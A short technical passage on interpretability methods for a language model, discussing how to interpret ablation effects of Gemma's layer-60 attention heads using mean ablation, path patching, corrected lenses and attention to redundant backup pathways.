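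Gemma's heads in layer 60 are hard to read with the logit lens, but ablating them has a noticeable effect. If they were ablated with zeros, the zeros themselves may have caused the damage, so it makes sense to repeat the test with average activations or activations from matched texts before looking for a hidden function. If the effect persists, path patching can trace it to later heads or MLP blocks, and a corrected lens may make the heads' output readable. The total effect alone shows that a component matters, but not what it contributes.

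If the reading is unclear and the effect is small, the component may have no role in the task. It may also make one of many weak contributions, or matter only for a behaviour the test didn't measure, as the broadcast heads do. Barez and colleagues note that redundant pathways make it hard to show that any component is strictly necessary. Ablating components one at a time can miss a backup that becomes important only after another component is removed.
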